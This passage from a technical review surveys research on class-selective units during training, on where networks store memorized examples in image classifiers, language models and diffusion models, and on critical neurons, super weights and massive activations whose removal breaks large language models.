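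Penalizing and rewarding class selectivity both made the networks favour certain classes at first. Ranadive and colleagues counted how often each network chose its five most frequent answers on the validation set, where a balanced classifier would choose each class about 50 times. For the first few epochs, those counts were higher with the regularizer than without it. The researchers suspect that a network with no selective units struggles to learn at first and settles on a few classes. But the comparison used only two networks per setting, and raising and lowering selectivity had the same effect, so the imbalance may just be a sign of disturbed training.

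### Shortcuts in a nearly linear network

Ranadive and colleagues propose that selective units help early in training because the network is then close to linear, meaning that its layers do little more than form weighted sums of their inputs. In their account, all the layers can learn to be class-selective together, and later layers can pass on what selective units in earlier layers provide. This gives the network a crude shortcut for classifying images. As training continues, the early layers learn more general features and the network stops using the shortcut.

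Their evidence is the similarity between layers, which they measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a method from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In its linear form, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where X and Y hold the activations of two layers on the same images, with one row per image and each column shifted to average zero. The symbol ‖·‖_F stands for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. In six ResNet-50 networks, the first group was very similar to all the later groups and to the output layer during the first few epochs. The similarity then dropped to a low level for the rest of training.

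High similarity doesn't establish that a network is linear. If a unit's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a ReLU replaces half of them with zero, which is far from linear, yet the CKA between its input and output is 0.73. A linear step can also produce low similarity. If a layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and the next layer copies 99 of them and amplifies the other tenfold, the CKA is only 0.20.

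CKA can also be high for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled versions of a ResNet-18 by adding separate random noise to all its weights. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the scrambled pair had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the effect of image similarity, the scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. They compared the same layer in different networks, but the same problem could arise when comparing different layers of one network, as Ranadive and colleagues did. If layers that have had little training still mostly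 reflect the similarity between images, they will have high CKA whether or not they share class-selective features.

Other studies give better reasons to think that networks are nearly linear early in training. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) compared networks during training with the best linear classifier for the same task. Until a network performed as well as that classifier, a linear model could account for almost all of its performance. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) shows mathematically that a two-layer network initially behaves in a similar way, like a linear function of its inputs, if training changes only the first layer. If training changes the second layer or both, the function also depends on the overall size of the input. However, the 2019 experiments used fairly small training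 steps, and neither study shows how long the nearly linear phase lasts in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Linearity could explain why information about classes appears in all layers at once, but not why it appears in single units. Two linear layers compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. For any rotation R of the units between them, this equals (W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁)x. The rotated network gives the same outputs, but a class signal that was in one unit may now be spread over many. To explain why the signal is in single units, something must distinguish the unit axes from other directions, such as the ReLU or batch normalization, both of which act on each unit separately.

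### Other reasons for the damage

The penalty at α = −20 is very large compared with the task loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.3 to 0 reduces the penalty by 6. An untrained network can therefore reduce its total loss almost as much by making its units respond equally to all classes as by learning the whole task.

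The penalty did little harm after the first epoch, even though cross-entropy is lower by then and the same penalty is larger relative to it. The penalty's relative size therefore can't explain the results by itself. The state of the network may matter more. After one epoch, the network has useful features, and destroying them would raise cross-entropy, so minimizing cross-entropy counteracts such changes. An untrained network has no useful features yet, so the penalty may push its weights towards values from which it learns poorly. This would also explain why the networks recovered when the penalty ended.

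The penalty may not have been specific to classes either. If Ranadive and colleagues computed the index on each mini-batch, most class averages came from a single image, so shuffling the labels would hardly have changed the penalty. It would have suppressed any unit that responds much more strongly to some images than to others, including detectors of general features needed to recognize every class. Comparing a penalty based on running class averages over many mini-batches with one based on equally large random groups of images would separate the effect of suppressing class selectivity from the effect of suppressing selectivity in general.

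Even weaker penalties can slow training. Leavitt and Morcos report that ResNet-18 needed 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best test accuracy without the regularizer, and up to 51 epochs with α between −2 and +1. Beyond that range, training often took more than one and a half times as long or became very variable. Ranadive and colleagues ran most of their comparisons for 20 epochs, so slower training could explain part of the gap at that point. Their 60-epoch run makes it unlikely that slower training explains the whole gap.

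Two other results count against a special need for early selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos also tried phasing the regularizer in over the first epochs, which should spare early selectivity, and the results were qualitatively similar to those from applying it at full strength from the start. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) found that training without labels can approximate the changes networks undergo in this period, although labels speed them up considerably. This suggests that much of what happens early on doesn't depend on telling the classes apart. However, Leavitt and Morcos used Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so their result may not carry over to full ImageNet.

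### How far selectivity is unnecessary

The claim that networks don't need class selectivity holds best for the early and middle layers of a network that has had at least an epoch of ordinary training. ResNets trained on ImageNet with a strong penalty on class selectivity from the start learned badly, whatever the exact reason. But Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start, and they removed most of the selectivity from CIFAR-10 networks while accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. So any early need for selectivity isn't universal, and it may depend on the number of classes or the difficulty of the task.

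The evidence on the last layers is mixed. When Leavitt and Morcos penalized only the last three, accuracy rose slightly in ResNet-18 under mild penalties and fell in ResNet-20. Ranadive and colleagues left the fourth and last group unpenalized, partly so that they could use large values of α without destroying accuracy. They note that their networks tolerated α = −20 after the first epochs, whereas Leavitt and Morcos saw serious damage from weaker penalties. But Leavitt and Morcos penalized every hidden layer in that work, so some of the extra tolerance may come from sparing the last group. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between starting epochs, because all those networks had the same layers penalized.

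### Selectivity over training in other architectures

Later studies have followed other kinds of selectivity through training, with mixed results. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found a similar rise and fall in correlations between neurons in a three-layer fully connected network. Neurons became correlated within about 10 training steps and formed a large connected group by about step 100. By the end of training, about 200,000 steps later, the group was smaller and more compact. Correlation is different from class selectivity, but a brief early phase when many neurons respond alike would fit the idea that layers first learn a crude common signal.

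In an image transformer, how selectivity changes during training depends on the layer's depth. *IRIS* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, with striped patterns at various angles and measured how selectively each neuron responded to one angle. The early layers developed most of their orientation selectivity very early in training and kept it. The deep layers gradually lost theirs, ending below the level of an untrained network. In ResNet-50, the early and middle layers lost class selectivity, while the last group kept it. The two results are compatible if each layer keeps the kind of selectivity suited to its depth, with selectivity for simple visual features near the input and for classes near the output.

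Selectivity may not peak early in language models. *TopK Language Models* (2025) measured how narrowly neurons in a 24-layer model respond to particular words and meanings, and found that the most specialized neurons became more specialized during training. For example, one neuron responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers during the first 1,000 steps, but later did so in nearly all layers. If this is typical, specialized neurons in language models develop over long training rather than being left over from its start. But this model keeps only the strongest activations in a layer, which may encourage specialization, and the study didn't test whether suppressing such neurons early would harm learning.

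## Which units hold memorized examples

An ablation curve averages over thousands of training examples, so it can't show whether one memorized example depends on many units or a few. Researchers can test this by removing units until the network stops giving a single mislabelled training image its wrong label. In image classifiers, removing about five units is usually enough. Researchers still disagree about whether those few units store the example or are only the weak points of a memory spread across much of the network.

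### Removing units until one prediction changes

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a ResNet-9, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to a wrong class. They then took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images and ran a greedy search on each:

1. Score every unit by the gradient, at that unit, of the loss on the chosen image minus the average loss on other training images:

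$$\ell(x_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\ell(x_j, y_j)$$

2. Set the unit with the highest score to zero.
3. Repeat until the network's prediction for the image changes.

The second term steers the search away from units the network needs for the rest of the training set. Tiny changes can flip a prediction for reasons unrelated to memorization, so the experimenters also averaged each prediction over five copies of the image with random noise added.

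Changing the network's prediction took an average of 5.1 unit removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the other training images was also about 10% higher after changing the prediction for a mislabelled image than after doing so for a correctly labelled one.

The units lay in many different layers, with a similar spread for both kinds of image. Earlier studies had placed memorization in the last few layers. Maini and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer at a time to its initial weights, then retraining only that layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Retraining did not use the mislabelled images, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce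 those labels.

If removing only a few units changes the prediction for a memorized example, the memorized label is easy to dislodge, but many more units may store it. A cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, so units that detect cats keep supporting "cat". Suppose 60 units each give "truck" half a point, for a total of 30, while the general features give "cat" 28. Removing five of the 60 leaves "truck" with 27.5 points and changes the prediction, although 55 units still support the memorized label. When a cat is labelled correctly, no other label has such strong support.

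The scoring rule may also raise the count for correctly labelled images. The units that help most with one ordinary cat image also help with other cat images, so the second term makes the search less likely to choose them. Repeating the search without that term, on images with equal leads over the runner-up class, would show how much of the threefold difference remains.

The number of removals is still useful for finding labelling errors. In a random pair of one mislabelled and one correctly labelled image, the mislabelled image needs fewer removals about 89% of the time. Two existing methods, based on how late a network learns an example and how soon it forgets one, score 87% and 93%.

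### Few units per example, many units in the network

A network can depend on many units overall even if each memorized example depends on only a few, because different examples depend on different units. For example, a hypothetical network of 1,000 units might have memorized 5,000 wrong labels, as many as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If each memorized label depends on nine randomly chosen units and is lost once five of them are removed, each unit supports 45 memorized labels on average, and practically every unit supports at least one.

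Now suppose that 31 units support each correctly labelled image, and that the network misclassifies the image once it loses 16 of them. Images of the same class can share the same 31 units, because the same features identify them all. Ten classes then need at most 310 units, and the network could lose the other 690 without changing how it classifies these images.

The model also reproduces the faster decline under random removal. The chance that an image keeps its label is:

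| Fraction of units removed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized label (9 units) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Correct label (31 units) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Both kinds of label can lose just under half of their supporting units without failing. But the share removed varies more in small groups, so random removal is more likely to take most of a group of nine than most of a group of 31. Memorized labels therefore fail sooner, even though no single unit is essential to any of them. The thresholds of five and 16 match the averages from the greedy search, but the group sizes are assumptions.

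Indirect evidence suggests that memorized examples add their own directions. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) measures how many independent directions the gradients of the training examples span, and how much each example contributes to that number. On data with human labelling errors, mislabelled examples made up 39.7% of the images tested but 94.4% of the 100 largest contributors. These are directions in which training changes the weights, so the result doesn't show how many units each example uses.

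### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also tried to decide in advance where a network would memorize. Their variant of dropout, called example-tied dropout, gives each training example a fixed set of units:

1. In each layer, reserve a fraction of the units as shared units, which are always on.
2. Assign each training example its own small set from the remaining units.
3. Whenever that example comes up in training, switch on the shared units and its own set, and silence everything else.
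4. After training, silence all the units that aren't shared.

Shared units receive updates from every example, so patterns common to many images accumulate in them. An example's own units are active far less often, which makes them better suited to memorizing a label that fits no pattern. A ResNet-9 has far fewer feature maps than CIFAR-10 has images, so the sets of units for different examples must overlap.

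The networks fitted nearly all of their wrong labels during training. Silencing the example-specific units then had these effects on accuracy:

| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

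Here, accuracy on mislabelled images means agreement with the wrong label, and some agreement is expected by chance. On CIFAR-10, the reduced network misclassifies 17.3% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 1.9% of its answers would match any given wrong label. The measured rate is 3.1%, which is not far above that. The same calculation gives 0.08% for MNIST and 1.2% for SVHN, close to the measured 0.1% and 1.4%. The shared units therefore retain almost no information about the wrong labels.

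The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on correctly labelled images fell by 9 percentage points, to 90.8%. Most of the images it no longer recognized were ambiguous or unusual, or had wrong labels in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorized them too. The remaining accuracy was still 8 points above test accuracy, which suggests that the shared units also learned something specific to the training images.

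Enlarging the shared part improves accuracy but allows more memorization. With a tenth of the units assigned to each example, raising the shared fraction from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy on correctly labelled images from 84.2% to 93.0% and agreement with the wrong labels from 2.9% to 4.9%. A network trained with ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.4 fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels.

Example-tied dropout shows that a network can keep memorized labels in chosen units when its training encourages this, but not that ordinary training separates them in the same way.

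### Exceptions built on a general rule

In small transformers under ordinary training, memorized answers depend on the general computation. Attention-head experiments by Du and colleagues suggested that each memorized answer draws on many inputs and intermediate results. They also found that their four-layer addition model works out much of the right answer to a mislabelled sum before replacing it with the memorized wrong one. When they applied the model's final output step to the activations one layer before the end, it gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorized wrong digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the shares were roughly 0% and 100%.

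The memorized answers also depend on some of those intermediate results. To work out who the crush of Adam's mentor is, a model first has to identify the mentor. Du and colleagues removed the directions in activation space from which a linear probe could read the mentor's name. This harmed memorized wrong answers too, though less than correct ones. A model could in principle memorize a wrong answer from the question alone, without identifying the mentor.

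For addition, they traced the effect to individual neurons. One model had memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). The neuron with the most influence on this answer normally responds strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for this problem fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. Its responses to other sums became noisier but kept largely the same overall pattern. When they restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the model lost much of its memory for wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

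A neuron like this one can matter a great deal to one memorized example while also helping to apply the general rule to thousands of others. The number of units an example depends on therefore doesn't show whether those units do anything else. The greedy search in image classifiers mainly measures that number, but removing memorized examples without side effects depends on what else the units do.

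Liu and Lu tried to divide all the units of a network into a generalizing and a memorizing set. In their arithmetic networks, which had some wrong answers to memorize, they ranked the units by a score they call neuron strength:

$$\text{Str}_m = \lVert w_m\rVert_\infty\;\phi\big(\lVert u_m\rVert_\infty + \lVert v_m\rVert_\infty\big)$$

Here u_m and v_m are unit m's weights from the two numbers in the problem, w_m contains its weights to the possible answers, φ is the activation function, and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The score estimates the most the unit can contribute to any answer. They added units one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, and kept the set with the highest accuracy on correctly labelled validation problems. They then started from the lowest-scoring unit and added others until the set reproduced a chosen share of the wrong answers.

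In sufficiently wide networks, the two sets had no units in common. Keeping only the generalizing set improved test accuracy, mostly when few answers were wrong. Keeping the dominant frequency in every unit's weights improved it much more. Filtering frequencies in the generalizing set alone also did worse than filtering them in the whole network. The units outside that set must therefore have held part of the rule.

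A second score, which measures how periodic a unit's weights are, worked about as well for addition but brought no noticeable improvement for multiplication, where neuron strength did help. Choosing the right units or directions thus requires some knowledge of the task. Frequency filtering has this limitation too, though it isn't confined to two-layer networks. In a transformer trained on modular addition, keeping only the top 20 frequencies in the output weights changed accuracy as follows:

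| Examples | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Training, correct answers | 100% | 98.1% |
| Training, wrong answers | 100% | 36.8% |
| Test | 76.8% | 87.8% |

The filter removed most of the memorized answers with little effect on the correct ones, but more than a third of the wrong answers remained.

### Memorization sinks in language models

Language models often memorize passages that occur many times in their training data. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small model on 20,000 short children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. For comparison, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories in a second dataset. After training, they tried two methods of finding and removing the units responsible for the repeated text. Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when the memorized text was an ordinary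 story than when it included random strings.

This could explain part of the disagreement with the image studies. Nothing else in the data supports a wrong label or a random string, so a network has to store either one as an exception. An ordinary story shares its grammar and plot conventions with other stories, so a model can memorize it largely with the units it uses for language in general. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorized examples separate from general patterns.

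One attempt to force a separation during training divided the units in each fully connected layer into two groups. Repeated stories updated only the memorization group, and all other text updated only the general group. This failed in two ways. Even with all its units in place, the model predicted new stories worse than a normally trained one, because the general units learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization units made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew as training went on.

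The second failure occurs because the memorization units remain active while the general units learn. Restricting which units learn from a text doesn't stop the general units from adjusting to the memorization units' output. For example, if the correct output for an ordinary sentence is 1 and the memorization units contribute 0.3, the general units learn to supply the other 0.7. Removing the memorization units then leaves an output of 0.7 instead of 1.

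Their alternative adapts example-tied dropout to text. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the units in these layers were shared and learned from every sequence. The remaining 30% formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each sequence's identifier switched on a fixed 30% of the pool whenever that sequence appeared. After training, the model ran without the pool.

This addresses both failures. The shared units learn from repeated text, and they can't come to rely on a particular sink because it is absent for most sequences. The paper attributes the buildup of memories in the sinks to differences in forgetting. A normal network partly forgets a story while it trains on other text and relearns it at the next repetition, which spreads the memory through all the units. A sink changes less between repetitions, so it retains more of the story and leaves less for the shared units to relearn.

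The small model with sinks was about as good as a normally trained one at predicting new stories. Removing the sinks raised its loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. These models also predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models that had seen each story only once.

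The separation is incomplete, and it needs a consistent identifier for each repeated text. It still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%. It also failed when each sequence activated 70% of the pool, because any two sequences then shared most of their sinks. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether a deliberate attempt could still extract the memorized text from the shared units.

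### Scoring units without labels

The greedy search stops when a predicted label changes, so it can't be applied to self-supervised encoders, which learn to represent images without labels. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, adapted the class selectivity index to such networks. Their score, UnitMem, compares individual training images instead of classes:

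$$\text{UnitMem}(u) = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

Here μ_max is unit u's response to the image that activates it most, averaged over the random crops and distortions used in training, and μ_rest is its mean response to all the other images. A unit that responds to only one training image scores 1.

High-scoring units appeared in every layer, although average scores rose with depth. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 with labels, most units in the later layers responded more selectively to a class than to a single image. In a self-supervised network with the same architecture, most units in every layer were more selective for a single image. This difference matches the training objectives, since the self-supervised network had to tell individual images apart.

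The images that produced the highest unit scores also tended to be the ones the encoder as a whole had memorized most, as measured separately by comparing encoders trained with and without each image. Removing high-scoring units lowered accuracy more than removing others. A linear classifier using the intact encoder's output classified 70.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Removing 10% of all units reduced this to 49.2% when the highest-scoring units were removed, 56.8% when the units were chosen at random, and 62.6% when the lowest-scoring units were removed.

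However, a high score doesn't prove memorization. If a unit's average responses to 5,000 images follow an exponential distribution, the largest will be about nine times the mean, which gives a score of 0.8, even if the network never trained on those images. A unit that detects a rare object would also score high if only one picture contained that object. Wang and colleagues found that training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single image, lowered the average score, but some units still scored high. Scoring the same units on unseen images would provide a baseline.

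### The dispute over image generators

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. For some prompts, they reproduce a training image almost exactly. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the units responsible in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They searched the layers that pass information from the prompt to the image and selected units that responded unusually strongly to a memorized prompt. They then switched these units off, turned them back on one at a time, and kept only those that had to stay off to prevent the copying.

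For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of selected units was four, and for 28 prompts a single unit was enough. Switching off the selected units lowered the similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 is identical. Switching off the same number of random units in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) reports that different groups of memorized prompts led to largely the same units and concludes that memorization occupies a compact part of the model.

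That overlap is also a reason to doubt that these units store the images. In the study by Hintersdorf and colleagues, two units in the first layer searched accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies, and two units can hardly contain the details of that many images. The researchers describe the units as triggers and say that other parts of the model do the copying.

A team that includes several of the same researchers later showed that the images survive the removal. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, pruned the model and then adjusted the numerical representation of the prompt, using gradient descent, to bring the training image back. They tested the earlier method and Wanda, which prunes individual weights according to their size and the activations they receive. The share of memorized images that the model could still reproduce was:

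| Method | With the original prompt | With the adjusted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the selected units | 20% | 99% |
| Pruning weights with Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The same 50 steps of prompt adjustment almost never reproduced images that the model hadn't memorized; reproducing those took more than 500 steps. This comparison is needed because an adjusted prompt could in principle supply the image itself, even if the model had no memory of it.

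The adjustment also worked from 100 random starting points for a single image. The activations for the resulting prompts differed from one another about as much as those for 100 different memorized images, and the pruning methods selected different weights for different prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models isn't local.

Their evidence clearly shows that the selected units are not the only place an image is stored. It is less decisive against other forms of local storage, because many routes from the prompt could still lead to the same small set of weights, and they compared activations only at the first denoising step, before most of the picture had formed.

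Attempts to erase the images favour the distributed view, though. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's weights so that the adjusted prompts produced similar but different pictures. Afterwards, new adjusted prompts could recover only 2% of the images, and general picture quality didn't suffer. Fine-tuning small add-on matrices instead of the full weights failed to remove the images. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda did remove them, but substantially damaged the model's ability to generate other pictures.

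## Language models that fail when a few units are removed

Silencing a few units can stop an image generator from copying a particular training picture, but in a language model it can destroy almost all of the model's abilities. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found such units in all 21 language models they tested, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Language models predict new text well, so they seem to contradict the finding of Morcos and colleagues that networks which generalize rely less on single directions.

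### The search for critical units

Qin and colleagues measured damage by perplexity. For a text of T tokens (words or parts of words), it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

where P is the probability the model gave to each token x_t after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among five equally likely tokens.

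The search for critical units had three steps:

1. Add random noise to the numerical representation of a text 100 times, and record how much each unit's activation changes on average.
2. Rank the units by this change.
3. Silence the first unit in the ranking, then the first two, then the first three, and stop when perplexity is at least ten times its original value.

The search needed only one passage of 30 tokens. Qin and colleagues then measured the effect of silencing the same units on other text, including samples from the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103:

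| Model | Units silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama 3 models choose among 128,256 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256. The damaged Llama model's perplexity was far higher because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens. It answered simple factual questions with strings of backslashes.

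In the paper's results, perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and about 2,200-fold in a model with 72 billion parameters. The abstract instead attributes the larger rise to the 72-billion-parameter model.

The number of units the search finds is an upper bound on the number needed to make a model fail. The search adds units strictly in order of rank, so a set of 28 or 45 may include many that contribute nothing to the failure. Some models are much harder to break than others. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, silencing even the 1,000 top-ranked units did not raise perplexity a hundredfold on the search text.

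### Sudden failure

Damage doesn't build up evenly as the critical units are removed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three, and Qin and colleagues silenced them one after another, asking it for the capital of France each time. With one unit silenced, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two silenced, this fell to 0.46, though "Paris" was still the most likely answer. With all three silenced, it fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens were more likely.

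They also tried every combination of the four critical units in two smaller models. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of silenced units:

| Units silenced | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1.59 million | 387,000 |

Testing these units one at a time would have made each of them look unimportant. In that respect they resemble redundant units.

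### What the paper counts as a neuron

Most of the critical units lie in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In the models studied here, such a block computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,h)\odot(W_{up}\,h), \qquad y = W_{down}\,a$$

Here h is the block's input, SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of a are the hidden units. The last matrix, called the down-projection, combines them into the outputs y, which the model adds to the running total that later layers take as input. In Llama-3.2-1B, each block has 8,192 hidden units and 2,048 outputs.

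Qin and colleagues identify each neuron only by its layer and index, and they find most of the critical ones in the down-projection. Because they test the neurons of the other two matrices separately, a critical neuron there is most likely one of the down-projection's 2,048 outputs. Silencing an output removes what all 8,192 hidden units contribute to one channel (position) of the running total, whereas silencing a hidden unit removes that unit's contribution to all 2,048 channels.

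The definition of a neuron also affects how rare critical units appear to be. Qin and colleagues report that the four in Llama-3.2-1B make up 6.43 of every 100 million neurons, which implies a total of 62 million. But the model's 16 layers have only 32,768 down-projection outputs, and four of those are 0.012%. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix and counts 1,245,184 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qin and colleagues don't explain how they count neurons, but their figures imply about 226 million in the similar Llama-3-8B.

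### Super weights and massive activations

Earlier work had found that language models can depend on even smaller parts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 70% to 35%. Removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test at the published locations in five models, and all five models failed. It also found that removing the largest weights had no effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

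The super weight in Llama-7B connects one hidden unit to one output of an early down-projection. It makes that output extremely large, and the large value persists through the later layers. Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this value where it first appeared. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had already described these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They call a value in the running total a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in the same model feeds channel 2533.

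Setting the four values to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average task accuracy from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. Setting four values of ordinary size to zero did not hurt performance.

The model relies on these channels for values that hardly vary with the text. The values therefore carry almost no information about the text, and a fixed number can replace them. Nearly all the damage from zeroing them comes from putting the network into a state that never occurred in training, which Li and Janson call spoofing. An experimenter who instead replaced them with their averages, as is usual in language models, would conclude that these values don't matter.

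### What the extreme values do

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them to the running total, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly finds that massive activations emerge in one layer and then constrain attention in later layers.

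Their effect depends on normalization. Before each block reads the running total h, which has d channels, the model rescales it to

$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

followed by a learned scale for each channel. Take an invented token with 4,096 channels, two of which hold values of 2,000 and 1,500 while the rest hold values of about 1. After rescaling, the ordinary values shrink to about 0.026. Almost nothing is left of what distinguishes this token from others with the same extreme values, so later layers receive nearly the same vector each time.

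Attention heads can use such a token as an attention sink. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, even when no earlier word is relevant, and a token with a nearly constant vector provides a default place for that weight.

The same arithmetic could explain the sudden failures, because one remaining extreme value is enough to keep the ordinary values small. Removing the value of 2,000 raises the ordinary values only from 0.026 to 0.043. Removing the 1,500 as well raises them to about 1, 39 times their usual size.

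Another test by Qin and colleagues is consistent with this. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they multiplied the outputs of the seven critical units by different factors:

| Factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.54 | 6.09 | 2,194 | 3.85 million | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of the critical units' outputs did far less harm than setting them to zero, so the size of the outputs seems to matter more than their direction. The location of these units is consistent with this, since most are in the first and last layers, where the model adds and cancels massive activations.

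Qin and colleagues argue that their critical units are not just outliers in scale. Models failed in the same way at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors as the cause but not massive activations. Removing the normalization step from one layer at a time didn't prevent the failure, though the other layers still had theirs. Their strongest evidence is that silencing up to 1,000 units chosen by activation strength did only modest damage. If the critical units were just the ones that produce massive activations, this method should have found them. Comparing the critical units with those that produce massive activations in the same model would help settle whether they are the same.

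Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, identified what triggers massive activations in six models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the trigger is channel 894 of the input to the second feed-forward block. For the first token of a random sequence, this channel had a value of 8.8, while every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in channel 894, but not if it was in either of two other channels.

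If the triggering channel has a large positive value x, a hidden unit with a positive gate weight g and an up-projection weight u has an activation of approximately

$$a \approx (g\,x)(u\,x) = g\,u\,x^2$$

so doubling the input quadruples the activation. In this block, a single hidden unit, number 1417, dominates the response to channel 894. Silencing that one hidden unit should therefore prevent the massive activations, whereas an experimenter who silences outputs has to remove several. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had proposed a similar quadratic mechanism, but it assumed that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this to be approximately true in only one of their six models.

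### Good models without this weakness

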